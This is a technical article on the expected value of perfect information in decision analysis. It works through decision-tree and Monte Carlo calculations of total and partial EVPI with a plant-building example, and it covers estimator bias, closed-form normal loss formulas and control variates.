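# The expected value of perfect information with continuous inputs: decision trees and Monte Carlo models

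## What perfect information is worth and how a decision tree computes it

The expected value of perfect information (EVPI) is the most that a risk-neutral decision maker should pay to learn an uncertain quantity before choosing between options. Information has value here only if it might change the choice. A firm that would build the same plant at any level of demand gains nothing from a demand forecast, however accurate. Health economists use EVPI to decide which questions are worth researching further, and oil companies can use it to judge whether a seismic survey could be worth its price.

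Perfect information can rarely be bought, but its expected value (EVPI) is useful because it is the most that any imperfect information could be worth, and it is usually easy to calculate. Kirkwood's *Decision Tree Primer* (2002) advises that if every available way of gathering information costs more than the EVPI, the analyst can reject them all without further study.

### Total and partial EVPI

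Write d for an option, θ for all the uncertain inputs taken together, and V(d, θ) for the payoff: the value, in money or utility, of option d when the inputs take the values θ. (Health economists call it net benefit.) On present knowledge the decision maker can do no better than pick the option with the highest expected payoff, the baseline option. Now suppose that someone reveals θ first. The decision maker picks whichever option is best for that θ, and looking ahead can expect the average of all those best payoffs. Total EVPI is the expected gain from learning every uncertain input in this way:

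total EVPI = E[ max_d V(d, θ) ] − max_d E[ V(d, θ) ]

Here max_d means the largest value over the options, and E means the average over whatever is uncertain. With perfect information, the decision maker takes the maximum for each θ and then averages those maximums. Without it, the decision maker averages the value of each option and then takes the largest average.

Partial EVPI is the expected gain from learning one input, or a chosen group of inputs, while the rest stay uncertain. Call the input of interest X and the rest Y. Someone who has learned X still has to compare options by their conditional expected payoffs, E[V(d, θ) | X], which average over the Y that remains unknown. So

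partial EVPI of X = E_X{ max_d E[ V(d, θ) | X ] } − max_d E[ V(d, θ) ]

Many authors call this quantity EVPPI. *A guide to value of information methods for prioritising research* describes it as the maximum expected benefit from further research on one input, and as a measure of how sensitive a model's conclusions are to that input.

When the inputs are continuous, with probability density p, the averages become integrals:

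total EVPI = ∫ max_d V(d, θ) p(θ) dθ − max_d ∫ V(d, θ) p(θ) dθ

partial EVPI of X = ∫ { max_d ∫ V(d, x, y) p(y | x) dy } p(x) dx − max_d ∫∫ V(d, x, y) p(x, y) dy dx

The partial version is harder to compute because it has an integral inside a maximum inside another integral. We have to evaluate the inner integral at every value of x before taking the maximum.

Neither EVPI nor partial EVPI can be negative, because a decision maker can always ignore the information. To show this for EVPI, let d* be the baseline option. Since d* is one of the options, max_d V(d, θ) ≥ V(d*, θ) for every θ. Averaging both sides over θ turns the right-hand side into max_d E[V(d, θ)], which is the term that the definition subtracts. The same argument works for partial EVPI with conditional expected payoffs in place of payoffs, because averaging E[V(d*, θ) | X] over X gives E[V(d*, θ)]. It also follows that information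 is worth nothing when the baseline option would remain the best choice whatever the information turned out to be.

Partial EVPI cannot exceed total EVPI either. When X has a known value x, someone who also knows Y can choose a different option for each y, while someone who knows only x must choose one option for all of them. Hence max_d E[V(d, θ) | X = x] ≤ E[max_d V(d, θ) | X = x], and averaging over x gives the first term of partial EVPI on the left and the first term of total EVPI on the right.

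### Where the idea came from

*The value of perfect information for the problem* (Boncompte Pons and Guerrero Manzano, 2024) traces the study of information's value to a 1926 note by Frank Ramsey and dates the concept of EVPI to the 1960s. The calculation is slightly older. *The Relationship Between Perfect and Imperfect Information in a Two-Action Risk-Sensitive Problem* (Bickel, 2008) credits Robert Schlaifer's 1959 book with closed-form formulas for a choice between a sure payoff and a normally distributed one.

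Two years later, Schlaifer and his Harvard colleague Howard Raiffa published a general treatment, *Applied Statistical Decision Theory* (1961). They set out backward induction in the first chapter and introduced the value of perfect information alongside opportunity loss in the fourth. They then worked out the EVPI of a single continuous quantity for problems with two options or any finite number. The book drew little attention at first. Raiffa guessed in his interview with Fienberg, *The Early Statistical Years* (2008), that the original printing sold about three hundred copies.

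Raiffa told Fienberg that his decision trees began as game trees, the branching diagrams of game theory, with the decision maker's own subjective probabilities at the chance nodes. He drew them because his less mathematical audiences could not follow the analysis without them. In *Decision Analysis*, Raiffa (2002) describes the standard tree, which has four moves: choose an experiment, see its result, choose an act, and find out the true value of the unknown quantity. Perfect information is the limiting case where the experiment's result is the true value, so the fourth move reveals nothing new.

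Ronald Howard's paper "Information Value Theory" (1966) gave perfect information its other common name, clairvoyance. Howard asked what a contractor in a sealed-bid auction should pay to learn the lowest rival bid. The contractor's own costs stay uncertain, so the answer is a partial EVPI, with continuous inputs.

### A plant to build or not

A firm can build a plant or leave the site empty. Leaving it empty pays 0. Building pays

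V = 1 + X + Y

in millions of pounds, where X is the effect of demand on profit and Y the effect of cost, each measured from its expected level. A positive Y means that costs come in below forecast. X and Y are independent with mean 0, and their standard deviations are 3 and 4. To put the problem on a tree, let X be either +3 or −3 and Y either +4 or −4, each value with probability 1/2. That keeps the means and the standard deviations right.

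Kirkwood's primer gives the usual notation. A square marks a decision node, where the decision maker picks a branch, and a circle marks a chance node, whose branches carry probabilities. Each path ends at an end point, which has a payoff. The reader follows the tree from left to right, but the calculation, called rollback or backward induction, runs from right to left. It takes the probability-weighted average at each chance node and the maximum at each decision node until it reaches the root.

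On present knowledge the decision comes first. The "build" branch leads to a chance node for X and then to one for Y, with four end points:

- X = +3 and Y = +4 pays 8
- X = +3 and Y = −4 pays 0
- X = −3 and Y = +4 pays 2
- X = −3 and Y = −4 pays −6

Rolling back over Y gives 4 on the branch X = +3 and −2 on the branch X = −3. Rolling back over X then gives 1 for building. The other option has a payoff of 0, so building is the baseline option and the tree is worth 1.

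An analyst can value perfect information by redrawing the tree with the chance nodes ahead of the decision. TreeAge's *Expected value of perfect information (EVPI)*, a page from the manual of a decision-tree program, describes this as moving the node to the left of the decision, and warns that the event itself still happens afterwards, so the decision maker can predict it but not control it. Demand for the plant's output will still unfold after the plant opens, but the firm now learns what it will be before it decides.

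With both nodes moved, the firm faces a separate decision in each of the four cases. It builds when V is 8 or 2, stays out when V is −6, and is indifferent when V is 0. The values at the decision nodes are 8, 0, 2 and 0, which average 2.5. Subtracting the 1 that the firm could expect without the information gives a total EVPI of 1.5.

To compute the partial EVPI of X, the tree places the X node before the decision and leaves the Y node after it. If X = +3, the expected payoff from building is 4, so the firm builds. If X = −3, it is −2, so the firm stays out and gets 0. The average is 2, and subtracting the expected payoff of 1 without information gives a partial EVPI of 1.0. If the Y node is moved instead, the expected payoff from building is 5 when Y = +4 and −3 when Y = −4, so the firm gets 5 or 0. The average is 2.5, and the partial EVPI of Y is 1.5.

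| Order of nodes, left to right | Value at the root (£ million) | Gain over present knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| decision, X, Y | 1.0 | – |
| X, Y, decision | 2.5 | 1.5 (total EVPI) |
| X, decision, Y | 2.0 | 1.0 (partial EVPI of X) |
| Y, decision, X | 2.5 | 1.5 (partial EVPI of Y) |

The principle behind the table, stated in Doss-Gollin's (2026) university lecture *Value of Imperfect Information*, is that the order of the nodes in the tree is the order of the maximum and the sum in the formula. Reordering the tree is therefore the same as swapping max and E in the definition.

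Learning Y alone is worth as much as learning everything, because once the firm knows Y, X can no longer change its choice. If Y = +4, the plant will earn 8 or 2, so building is right in both cases. If Y = −4, the plant will earn 0 or lose 6, so staying out is at least as good in both.

A quick way to check the total is to compute the expected opportunity cost of the baseline option, which is the average amount by which that option falls short of the best option in each case. Boncompte Pons and Guerrero Manzano, following Szaniawski's 1967 treatment of finite decision problems, note that this equals EVPI. Building is a mistake in only one of the four cases, the one that pays −6. The shortfall there is 6 and the probability is 1/4, which gives 1.5 again.

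The partial EVPIs of separate inputs need not add up to the total EVPI. Here they sum to 2.5, while the total is 1.5. Bickel cites a 1989 proof by Samson and colleagues that the sum can be higher or lower than the total, even when the inputs are independent. It is lower if building the plant instead pays −5 + X + Y. Learning only that X = +3 raises the expected payoff to −2, and learning only that Y = +4 raises it to −1, so the firm would not build in either case and both partial EVPIs are zero. But a quarter of the time both inputs are high and the plant pays 2, so total EVPI is 0.5, and an analyst who discards every input with zero partial EVPI may lose that value.

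An analyst moving a node to the left also has to be careful about which decision it passes. In TreeAge's example of an oil-drilling tree, the root decision is whether to commission a seismic test. The program calculates that knowing the oil reserves before that decision is worth $437,632, far more than knowing them just before drilling. TreeAge calls the larger figure meaningless because someone who already knows how much oil is there has no use for a seismic test.

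### Dependent inputs

Independence made the reordering easy. A tree that shows X before Y carries the probabilities of X on its first set of branches and those of Y given X on the next. Putting Y ahead of the decision and X behind it calls for the opposite pair, the probability of Y on its own and the probability of X given Y. When the inputs are independent, both pairs contain the same numbers. When they are not, Bayes' rule has to supply the new ones:

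P(X | Y) = P(Y | X) P(X) / P(Y)

Kirkwood calls this flipping the probability tree. Calculating total EVPI does not require flipping, because X and Y can move ahead of the decision together in their original order.

In a worked example from Doss-Gollin's lecture, the dependent pair is the weather and a forecast of it. Rain has a probability of 0.3, and the forecast predicts rain on 90% of wet days and 20% of dry days. Someone deciding whether to take an umbrella sees the forecast first, so they need the chance of rain given the forecast. The chance of a rain forecast is 0.41, and Bayes' rule puts the chance of rain at 0.66 after a rain forecast and about 0.05 after a dry one. If an umbrella costs $5 and a soaking costs $50, the forecast is worth $1.45 and perfect knowledge of the weather is worth $3.50.

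### What the figures assume

The definitions assume that information is free and arrives before the choice. The formula gives the gain before any payment, so the decision maker compares it with the price afterwards. The timing assumption matters more, as an example in Kirkwood's primer shows. A metals broker can buy a shipment of ore that will earn $3 million if an import licence is approved and lose $1 million if it is not, at even odds. Buying without knowing the licence decision has an expected value of $1 million. Knowing it today would raise that to $1.5 million, so the EVPI is $0.5 million. The broker could also wait for the decision, but there is a 70% chance that a competitor would take the ore in the meantime. Waiting is therefore worth only $0.45 million, less than buying now without the information.

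A risk-neutral decision maker cares only about the expected payoff. Bickel considers an oil well that a company can choose not to drill, whose value is normally distributed with mean $10 million and standard deviation $20 million. Perfect information is worth $3.96 million to a risk-neutral company. It is worth $4.90 million to a risk-averse one (exponential utility, risk tolerance $100 million), because that company values drilling without information at $8 million and has more to gain from avoiding a dry well. Risk aversion does not always raise the value of perfect information. Bickel reports a result by Mehrez that a risk-averse decision maker never pays more for it than a risk-neutral one when the risky option's expected value is no higher than the value of the sure alternative.

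Boncompte Pons and Guerrero Manzano object to using EVPI for one-off decisions. In their example, a landowner can sell for $90,000 or drill for $100,000, with a one-in-four chance of oil that would net $700,000. EVPI is $142,500, but they find it implausible that anyone would pay this when drilling reveals the same thing for $100,000, and they would cap the price at $90,000. But drilling a dry site also forfeits the sale, so learning by drilling costs $190,000 when there is no oil. An owner who pays the full $142,500 for the information gains $557,500 if there is oil and loses $52,500 if there isn't, compared with a gain of $700,000 or a loss of $100,000 from drilling without it. Both gambles have a mean of $100,000, but the worst-case loss is smaller with the information. The remaining objection is to using expected values for one-off choices, and it applies to the decision to drill as much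 as to the price of the information.

Every EVPI depends on a stated prior, the probability distribution that describes present knowledge. Iskandar (2026), in *Value of Information under Imprecise Probabilities*, points out that the prior is used both to rank the options and to weight the possible discoveries, and recommends reporting a range of values when the evidence cannot single out one distribution. For the plant, total EVPI is 5q − max(0, 8q − 3), where q is the probability that Y = +4. If the firm can only place q between 0.25 and 0.75, total EVPI is 1.25 at the low end and 0.75 at the high end, but it peaks at 1.875 when q = 0.375, where the firm is indifferent between building and staying out. Iskandar proves that EVPI is concave in the prior in general, so its lowest value is at an extreme of the permitted set, but its highest may lie inside, where checking only the extremes would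 miss it.

The two-valued prior for the plant is also a simplification. The firm's actual prior makes X and Y independent normal variables with mean 0 and standard deviations 3 and 4, so V is normal with mean 1 and standard deviation 5. The same definitions apply, but the values 1.5, 1.0 and 1.5 above are exact only for the tree with four end points.

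## Why a Monte Carlo sample cannot be rolled back like a tree

With normal priors on X and Y, the plant problem no longer has four end points. Analysts often handle continuous inputs with Monte Carlo simulation. A computer picks values of X and Y at random from their distributions, calculates each option's payoff, and repeats this hundreds or thousands of times. Each pair of values is a draw, and an option's average payoff over all the draws estimates its expected payoff.

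Chávez and Henrion (1994), in *Efficient Estimation of the Value of Information in Monte Carlo Models*, give two reasons why continuous models were becoming the norm in decision analysis. Reducing a continuous quantity to a few values is an unnecessary approximation, and Monte Carlo methods can handle thousands of uncertain variables. But computing the value of information is less intuitive in a continuous model. In a tree, the analyst moves the chance nodes to be observed to the front and rolls back. With continuous variables, they write, "we have no tidy way of reversing the uncertainty".

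Rolling back a Monte Carlo sample like a tree gives the wrong value for knowledge of X, even though the sample looks a lot like a tree. Each draw is a path with a value of X, a value of Y and a payoff at the end, and all the paths are equally likely. To roll the sample back, an analyst would put X ahead of the decision, choose the best option on each branch and average the results. An example with six draws shows how this goes wrong.

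### One draw to a branch

The draws below are invented, and their averages match the true means. They are listed in order of increasing X, with payoffs in millions of pounds.

| X | Y | Payoff from building, V | Larger of V and 0 | Expected payoff from building given X, 1 + X | Larger of 1 + X and 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −3.9 | +5.2 | 2.3 | 2.3 | −2.9 | 0 |
| −2.2 | −3.6 | −4.8 | 0 | −1.2 | 0 |
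| −0.7 | +1.9 | 2.2 | 2.2 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| +0.8 | −4.5 | −2.7 | 0 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| +1.9 | +2.6 | 5.5 | 5.5 | 2.9 | 2.9 |
| +4.1 | −1.6 | 3.5 | 3.5 | 5.1 | 5.1 |
| **Average** | | 1.0 | 2.25 | 1.0 | 1.68 |

In the two-valued tree, rollback averaged the payoffs at the two end points on the branch X = +3 before comparing building with staying out. In the sample, the "branch" X = −3.9 has only one draw, so the average payoff from building there is that draw's payoff, 2.3, and the firm builds.

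But a firm that knew only that X = −3.9 would expect to lose 2.9 by building, so it would stay out. The plant makes money in this draw because Y happens to be +5.2, and choosing the larger of 2.3 and 0 amounts to letting the firm see Y as well. At X = +0.8, a firm that knew only X would expect to gain 1.8, so it would build, and it would lose 2.7. In the attempted rollback it stays out, avoiding a loss it could not have foreseen from demand alone.

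The attempted rollback gives an average of 2.25, which is 1.25 more than the 1.0 the firm expects without information. The correct calculation uses the last column and gives a gain of 0.68. If the analyst sorts the draws by Y to find the value of knowing Y, each value of Y also occurs only once, so the maxima are the same six numbers in a different order and the answer is again 1.25.

More draws do not help, because any single value of a continuous input has probability zero. A million draws give a million different values of X, each paired with one value of Y. For the plant, as the sample grows, the estimates for X and Y both approach the total EVPI of 1.53 instead of the partial EVPI for each input. The true partial values, from a formula explained in the next section, are 0.76 for X and 1.15 for Y.

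Rolling back a Monte Carlo sample one draw at a time makes every input look equally worth learning, which defeats the purpose of calculating partial EVPI. Strong and Oakley (2013), in *An Efficient Method for Computing Single-Parameter Partial Expected Value of Perfect Information*, use a hypothetical choice between two treatments with 19 uncertain inputs. Total EVPI is £1,046, and 13 of the inputs have a partial EVPI of less than a penny. This mistake would give all 19 a partial EVPI of £1,046.

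### A maximum between two expectations

The first term of partial EVPI is

E_X{ max_d E[ V(d, θ) | X ] }

The two averages cannot be merged into a single average over all the inputs, because a maximum is taken between them. Brennan, Kharroubi and colleagues (2007) note in *Calculating partial expected value of perfect information via Monte Carlo sampling algorithms* that the two may look like a single average.

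When each branch holds one draw, there is nothing for the inner average to work on. The maximum applies to the payoffs themselves, and the calculation becomes

E_X{ E[ max_d V(d, θ) | X ] } = E[ max_d V(d, θ) ]

which is the first term of total EVPI. The maximum has changed places with the inner expectation.

The error can only be upwards, because partial EVPI never exceeds total EVPI. This follows from Jensen's inequality, which states that the average of a convex function is at least as large as the function of the average. A function is convex if a straight line between any two points on its graph never passes below the graph. The larger of V and 0 is convex in V, because its graph is flat up to zero and then rises. For a given value of X, the error is zero only if one option is at least as good as the others for every value of Y that is still possible.

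In the plant problem the size of the error depends on X:

| X | Correct value after learning X | Value if the maximum comes first | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 0 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| −1 | 0 | 1.60 | 1.60 |
| +3 | 4 | 4.33 | 0.33 |
| +9 | 10 | 10.01 | 0.01 |

The error is largest at X = −1, the switching point, where building and staying out have the same expected payoff. The better option there depends entirely on Y, so seeing Y is worth the most. At X = +9, the firm would build for almost any Y, so seeing Y adds almost nothing. Averaged over the distribution of X, the error is 0.77, the difference between 1.53 and 0.76.

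Averaging too early causes the opposite error. If the analyst averages each option's payoff over all the draws and then takes the maximum, the result in the six-draw table is 1.0. Subtracting the 1.0 that the firm expects without information leaves zero. The answer is zero in every problem, because the first term has become max_d E[V(d, θ)], the same as the second. In a tree, this calculation would put the decision before both X and Y, and rolling back one draw at a time would put it after both, but partial EVPI requires the decision to come between them.

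Strong and Oakley's method shows how the two errors are related. They sort a single sample by the input of interest, cut it into blocks of equal size, average each option's payoff within each block, and take the highest average in each block. Their estimate equals total EVPI when each block holds one draw, and falls to zero when one block holds the whole sample. At block sizes in between, the draws in a block have nearly the same value of the input of interest but varied values of the others, roughly as on a branch of a tree. For one input with an exact partial EVPI of £612.38, a million draws in blocks of 1,000 gave £612.63. The estimate was stable for block sizes from 100 to 100,000.

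According to Brennan and colleagues, some published British case studies from the late 1990s made a different mistake. Instead of partial EVPI, they calculated the expected opportunity loss that remains after learning an input. That loss equals total EVPI minus partial EVPI, which for the plant is 0.77 for demand (X) and about 0.4 for cost (Y). A firm that ranked its research by these figures would study demand first, although learning about cost is worth more.

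### What a sample can still provide

Total EVPI can be calculated directly from a sample. Someone who learns every input has no uncertainty left to average over, so it is correct to choose the best option in each draw. Brennan and colleagues likewise call the inner loop of their simulation redundant for total EVPI. If the sample is a table with a row for each draw and a column for each option, total EVPI is the average of the row maxima minus the largest column average. The voi package for the statistical language R implements this formula in the file *R/evpi.R*. The formula uses only the payoffs, not the values of X and Y, which is why the attempted rollback could not distinguish between the inputs.

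The rule about the order of nodes also still applies. Doss-Gollin describes the integral in the continuous formula as the compact version of an infinite tree. On that tree, the branch X = −3.9 would lead to every possible value of Y, and rollback would work. The sample contains only one of those values, so the average over them can't be computed.

A random sample can still be rolled back when X takes only a few values, so sampling alone does not cause the problem. Suppose demand had only two levels, so that X was +3 or −3, while Y stayed normal. A sample of 1,000 draws would contain about 500 with X = +3, each with a different Y. Their average payoff from building would be close to 4, with a standard error of about 0.18. The analyst could group the draws by X, average within each group and take the maximum, just as in a tree.

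Making the inputs discrete does not always help, though. Ten inputs with three values each have 59,049 possible combinations. If the values have probabilities of 30%, 40% and 30%, only about ten pairs among 1,000 independent draws would match on all ten inputs. If an analyst wanted the value of learning those ten inputs together, with others still uncertain, nearly every branch would again hold only one draw.

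A sample can also be used to value a decision rule, provided the rule depends only on what the decision maker will know. Suppose the firm will build whenever X is above −1. When this rule is applied to each draw, the decision does not depend on Y, although the payoff does. Over a large sample the average payoff approaches 1.76, which gives the correct partial EVPI of 0.76. If the firm instead builds whenever X is above 0, the gain is only 0.70. No rule based on X alone can have an expected gain above the partial EVPI, because the partial EVPI is the expected gain from the best such rule.

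Finding that best rule requires the conditional expected payoff. For the plant it is 1 + X, so the switching point is easy to find. A large simulation model may have no formula for it, in which case the analyst has to estimate it with an inner loop of fresh draws or by regression on the existing sample.

### The dispute over trees and sampling

Decision analysts disagreed about whether this difficulty was a reason to avoid sampling. According to Smith (1993), in *Moment Methods for Decision Analysis*, analysts usually replaced each continuous distribution with a discrete approximation. Smith adds that they were comfortable doing so but had given relatively little thought to how it affected their results.

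In *Decision analysis in projects*, a tutorial for project managers, Schuyler (1994) recommends trees for sequences of decisions and gives the value of information as an example, but says that either trees or simulation can in principle solve any decision problem. The tutorial uses simulation to value an inspection. A gold mine needs a wastewater plant and can spend a month and $30,000 inspecting a used one before choosing between it and two new ones. The simulation put the expected saving from inspecting first at $96,000, with a standard error of $4,200. The inspection gives an estimate, with random error, of how long the used plant will take to get ready. The simulation bases the choice on this estimate because the true time is unknown when the choice is made.

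Some analysts went further than Schuyler. *Expected value of information*, a documentation page for the decision-modelling program Analytica, reports a claim that valuing information about a single quantity is hard or impossible with Monte Carlo simulation, and that analysts should therefore convert continuous distributions to discrete ones. In Analytica's *Estimation of the EVI using Monte Carlo*, Henrion describes the argument for trees as the claim that sampling either cannot give the value of information or needs M² model evaluations, where M is the sample size, and he calls this a misconception.

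The figure of M² applies to one method, in which an analyst draws M values of X and, for each of them, M values of the remaining inputs. With M = 1,000, this requires a million model runs for each option. Analytica has a function that works this way, but according to its documentation the computation is often too heavy. A million runs take a moment with the plant's one-line formula but would take almost two years with a reservoir model that needs a minute per run.

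Henrion's alternative uses only 10 to 20 values of the input of interest, each combined with a full sample of the others. With 20 values and 1,000 draws, his formula gives 120,000 evaluations to find the value of information about X and Y separately for the plant. The M² method would need four million for the same two inputs and two options. Henrion's method saves evaluations by letting many draws share each value of X, as they do in a tree. It reduces only the input of interest to a few values and leaves the others continuous, whereas a tree must reduce every input to a few values.

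Other arguments for trees have little to do with the value of information. Schulze (2010), a developer of decision-tree software, argues that trees cover the range of outcomes more efficiently. A tree with five inputs at three values each has 243 paths, and Schulze estimates that a simulation would need 40,000 trials to cover the extremes equally well. But Schulze expects simulation to need fewer trials than a tree when there are many uncertainties and the analyst wants only the expected value. EVPI is a difference between expected values, so more efficient coverage of the range is no reason to prefer a tree for calculating it.

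The oil industry had the same disagreement. *Discretization, Simulation, and Swanson's (Inaccurate) Mean* (Bickel, Lake and Lehman, 2011) cites two papers that suggested simulation and a third, by Willigers, that recommended discretisation because it was faster. One of the first two, by Arild and colleagues, compared the methods on a value-of-information problem and got different answers. The problem had no exact solution, so the comparison could not show which answer was more accurate.

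Bickel and colleagues found that the best discretisations were as accurate as tens of thousands of Monte Carlo trials. They judged accuracy by how well a few points preserve the mean, variance and other moments of a distribution. That test does not establish how accurate a tree is for partial EVPI, where a maximum is taken after the inner average and before the outer one. *Value of information and the accuracy of discrete approximations*, a thesis on the value of well tests, favours trees over simulation. But it warns that the usual rules about the accuracy of discrete models do not hold when a decision comes between two discretised quantities, as it does in the thesis's trees.

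## Computing the value of learning every uncertain input

Total EVPI, unlike partial EVPI, needs only one loop of draws. The analyst averages the highest payoff in each draw (the row maxima) and subtracts the highest average payoff of any single option (the largest column average).

The analyst must evaluate every option on the same draws. Suppose the firm were choosing between two identical plants, both with payoff V. Information about V is worthless for that choice, because the two payoffs are always equal. But if the analyst ran each plant on its own set of draws, one plant would look better in each row, and the procedure would value the information at about £2.8 million.

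Here are five invented draws for the firm's real choice, in millions of pounds:

| X | Y | Build | Stay out | Higher payoff | Gain over building |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +2.4 | +3.1 | 6.5 | 0 | 6.5 | 0 |
| −4.0 | +1.2 | −1.8 | 0 | 0 | 1.8 |
| +0.6 | −5.3 | −3.7 | 0 | 0 | 3.7 |
| −1.5 | +4.8 | 4.3 | 0 | 4.3 | 0 |
| +3.0 | −2.3 | 1.7 | 0 | 1.7 | 0 |
| **Average** | | 1.4 | 0 | 2.5 | 1.1 |

The higher payoffs average 2.5 and the better option averages 1.4, so the estimate of total EVPI is 1.1. Averaging the last column, which shows the shortfall from choosing the better option in every draw, gives the same figure. TreeAge's *Expected Value Of Perfect Information*, a manual page on simulation results, describes this second method. The program finds the option with the best average, then compares it with the best option in each draw. A draw counts as zero if the two are the same, and otherwise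 counts as the difference between their payoffs. In the manual's example, the best strategy in one draw is worth 125,198 and the strategy with the best average is worth 109,562, so that draw contributes 15,636.

The separate gains are worth keeping. Analytica has a function that returns them as a probability distribution, whose mean is the total EVPI. For the plant, 58% of the gains are zero over many samples, because building was already the right choice. The other 42% average about £3.6 million.

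### The exact answer for a normal payoff difference

With two options, total EVPI is the average loss from choosing the baseline option when it is the wrong one. Let V now stand for the baseline option's payoff minus the other option's, and suppose that V is normal with mean μ ≥ 0 and standard deviation σ. The baseline option is wrong when V is negative, and the loss is then −V. So

total EVPI = ∫ (−v) (1/σ) φ((v − μ)/σ) dv, taken over v from −∞ to 0

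where φ is the standard normal density. Substitute z = (v − μ)/σ and write k = μ/σ. The upper limit becomes −k, and the integral splits in two:

total EVPI = −μ ∫ φ(z) dz − σ ∫ z φ(z) dz, both taken over z from −∞ to −k

The integral of φ(z) is 1 − Φ(k), where Φ is the cumulative normal probability. Since the derivative of φ(z) is −zφ(z), the integral of zφ(z) is −φ(k). Therefore

total EVPI = σφ(k) − μ(1 − Φ(k)) = σ[φ(k) − k(1 − Φ(k))] = σL(k)

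L is the unit normal loss function. It gives the $3.96 million for Bickel's oil well, with σ = 20 and k = 0.5. According to Brennan and colleagues, the first health economists to calculate EVPI looked L up in printed tables.

L falls quickly, from 0.399 at k = 0 to 0.083 at k = 1 and 0.008 at k = 2. Information is worth most when the firm is indifferent between the options, and very little when the baseline option leads by two standard deviations. In this problem, a larger σ always raises the value of information if the mean is fixed. Bickel cites a 1974 result by Gould that greater uncertainty does not always raise it in other problems.

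The formula also gives the partial values for the plant. Once the firm knows X, it compares an expected payoff of 1 + X with zero, and 1 + X is normal with mean 1 and standard deviation 3. The calculation for Y is the same, except that the standard deviation is 4.

| What the firm learns | Standard deviation | k | Value (£ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| X and Y | 5 | 0.2 | 5L(0.2) = 1.534 |
| X only | 3 | 1/3 | 3L(1/3) = 0.763 |
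| Y only | 4 | 0.25 | 4L(0.25) = 1.145 |

The two partial values add up to 1.908, which is more than the total value of perfect information. The plant's expected payoff is so close to zero that bad news about either demand or cost is often enough to stop the project. When both are bad, either piece of news would save the firm from the same loss, so adding the partial values counts that avoided loss twice.

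If the plant's expected payoff were high enough, the two inputs would instead be worth more together than separately. *Additivity of Information Value in Two-Act Linear Loss Decisions with Normal Priors* (Keisler, 2005) derives the conditions under which this happens for two independent inputs in this kind of problem. For the plant, the change comes at an expected payoff of about £2.5 million, half a standard deviation above zero. At £4 million, the partial values sum to 0.46 and the total is 0.60, because it usually takes bad news about both inputs to change the decision.

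The formula covers two options. Lee, Gustafson and Sadatsafavi (2023), in *Closed-Form Solution of the Unit Normal Loss Integral in 2 Dimensions*, extended it to three options whose two payoff differences have a joint normal distribution. They applied it to a trial of three inhaler treatments in 449 patients with chronic lung disease. With a year of healthy life valued at $50,000, their formula gave a total EVPI of $1,019 per patient. Resampling the trial data 1,000 times gave $976, with a standard error of $61, so the two estimates agree. Lee and colleagues believe that no closed form exists for an arbitrary number of options. They warn that the formula can give misleading results if the payoff differences are not normal. The one-loop procedure has neither limitation, but its answer contains sampling error.

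### Why the estimate tends to be too low

The average of the row maxima is an unbiased estimate of the first term of total EVPI. The highest column average is a biased estimate of the second, because taking the maximum favours whichever option was lucky in the sample. It is too high on average, and the analyst subtracts it, so Brennan and colleagues conclude that the estimate of total EVPI is biased downwards. (A small inner loop pushes estimates of partial EVPI upwards.)

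Changing one value in the five-draw table shows how this happens. If Y in the top row had been −5.9 instead of +3.1, building would have paid −2.5 in that draw and averaged −0.4 over the sample. Staying out, which pays 0, would have looked like the baseline option, and the estimate would have been 1.2, the average of the higher payoff in each draw. But building is the true baseline option, and the average gain over building would have been 1.6.

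The average of N values of V is normal with mean 1 and standard deviation 5/√N, so the highest column average has an upward bias of (5/√N) L(√N/5). This is £250,000 for ten draws, about £4,000 for a hundred and less than a penny for a thousand. The bias shrinks more slowly with additional draws when the options have similar expected payoffs. If the plant's expected payoff were exactly zero, a thousand draws would still leave a bias of £63,000, or 3% of the total EVPI.

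Choosing the baseline option from a separate sample, then averaging the gains relative to that option, removes the bias if the choice is right. If the choice is wrong, the estimate is too high by the difference in expected payoff between the best option and the one chosen. An analyst who took staying out as the baseline would find an average gain of £2.534 million, which is exactly £1 million too high.

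### Draw-by-draw gains and control variates

For the plant, random error is a bigger problem than bias with a thousand draws. The gains over building have a standard deviation of 2.57, so their average has a standard error of 2.57/√1000, or 0.081, which is about 5% of the estimated value of perfect information.

The analyst happens to know that the expected payoff from building is exactly 1. It might seem better to use that fact, averaging only the row maxima and subtracting 1, but the standard error then rises to 0.103. A sample with too many good draws raises the row maxima and the average payoff from building together. Subtracting the sample's own average removes part of that luck, while subtracting the true mean leaves all of it in. (In the five-draw table, subtracting 1 gives 1.5, which is closer to the truth than 1.1, but only by chance.)

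Brennan and colleagues compared the two forms in nested sampling for partial EVPI, with 100 outer and 100 inner draws. They ran each form 30 times on 20 combinations of model and input group. When the payoffs of the two treatments were almost uncorrelated, taking differences within each outer draw reduced the standard deviation of the estimates by only 1% on average. When the treatments shared a model of how patients' response changes over time, their payoffs had correlations of 0.33 to 0.71, and the average reduction was 9%. They add that negatively correlated payoffs would make the differences noisier than the separate averages.

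An analyst does not have to choose between the forms. Friedli, Papaioannou and Straub (2026), in *The Last Expectation*, connect them through control variates. A control variate is a quantity with a known mean, whose error in the sample helps to correct the error in the estimate. Here it is the payoff of the baseline option. In terms of payoffs, their estimate is

average of row maxima − [α × sample average of the baseline option + (1 − α) × its true mean]

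Setting α = 1 gives the draw-by-draw gains, and α = 0 gives the row maxima minus the true mean. The variance is lowest when α equals the covariance of the baseline payoff and the row maximum, divided by the variance of the baseline payoff. Draw-by-draw gains have lower variance than row maxima alone if this ratio is above one half.

For the plant, the best α is Φ(0.2), or 0.58, which is also the probability that building is the right choice. Using this α reduces the standard error to 0.047. The draw-by-draw form would need about three times as many draws to reach the same standard error.

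| Estimate for the plant from 1,000 draws | Standard error (£ million) |
|---|---|
| Row maxima, subtracting the true mean of 1 | 0.103 |
| Gains over building, draw by draw | 0.081 |
| Combination with α = 0.58 | 0.047 |

In practice the analyst has to estimate α, and estimating it from the same draws introduces a small bias. Friedli and colleagues avoid this by splitting the sample in half and applying the α estimated from each half to the other. The analyst also needs the true mean of the baseline option, which usually comes from a much larger run of that option alone.

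Their study concerns a harder problem than total EVPI. They value continuous, imperfect measurements, such as a noisy reading of soil strength, so they need the expected cost of each action given every possible reading. They assume that these conditional costs are accurate, but achieving that accuracy can take thousands of model runs per reading. For total EVPI, the assumption holds automatically if the model's payoff is fixed once every input has a value.

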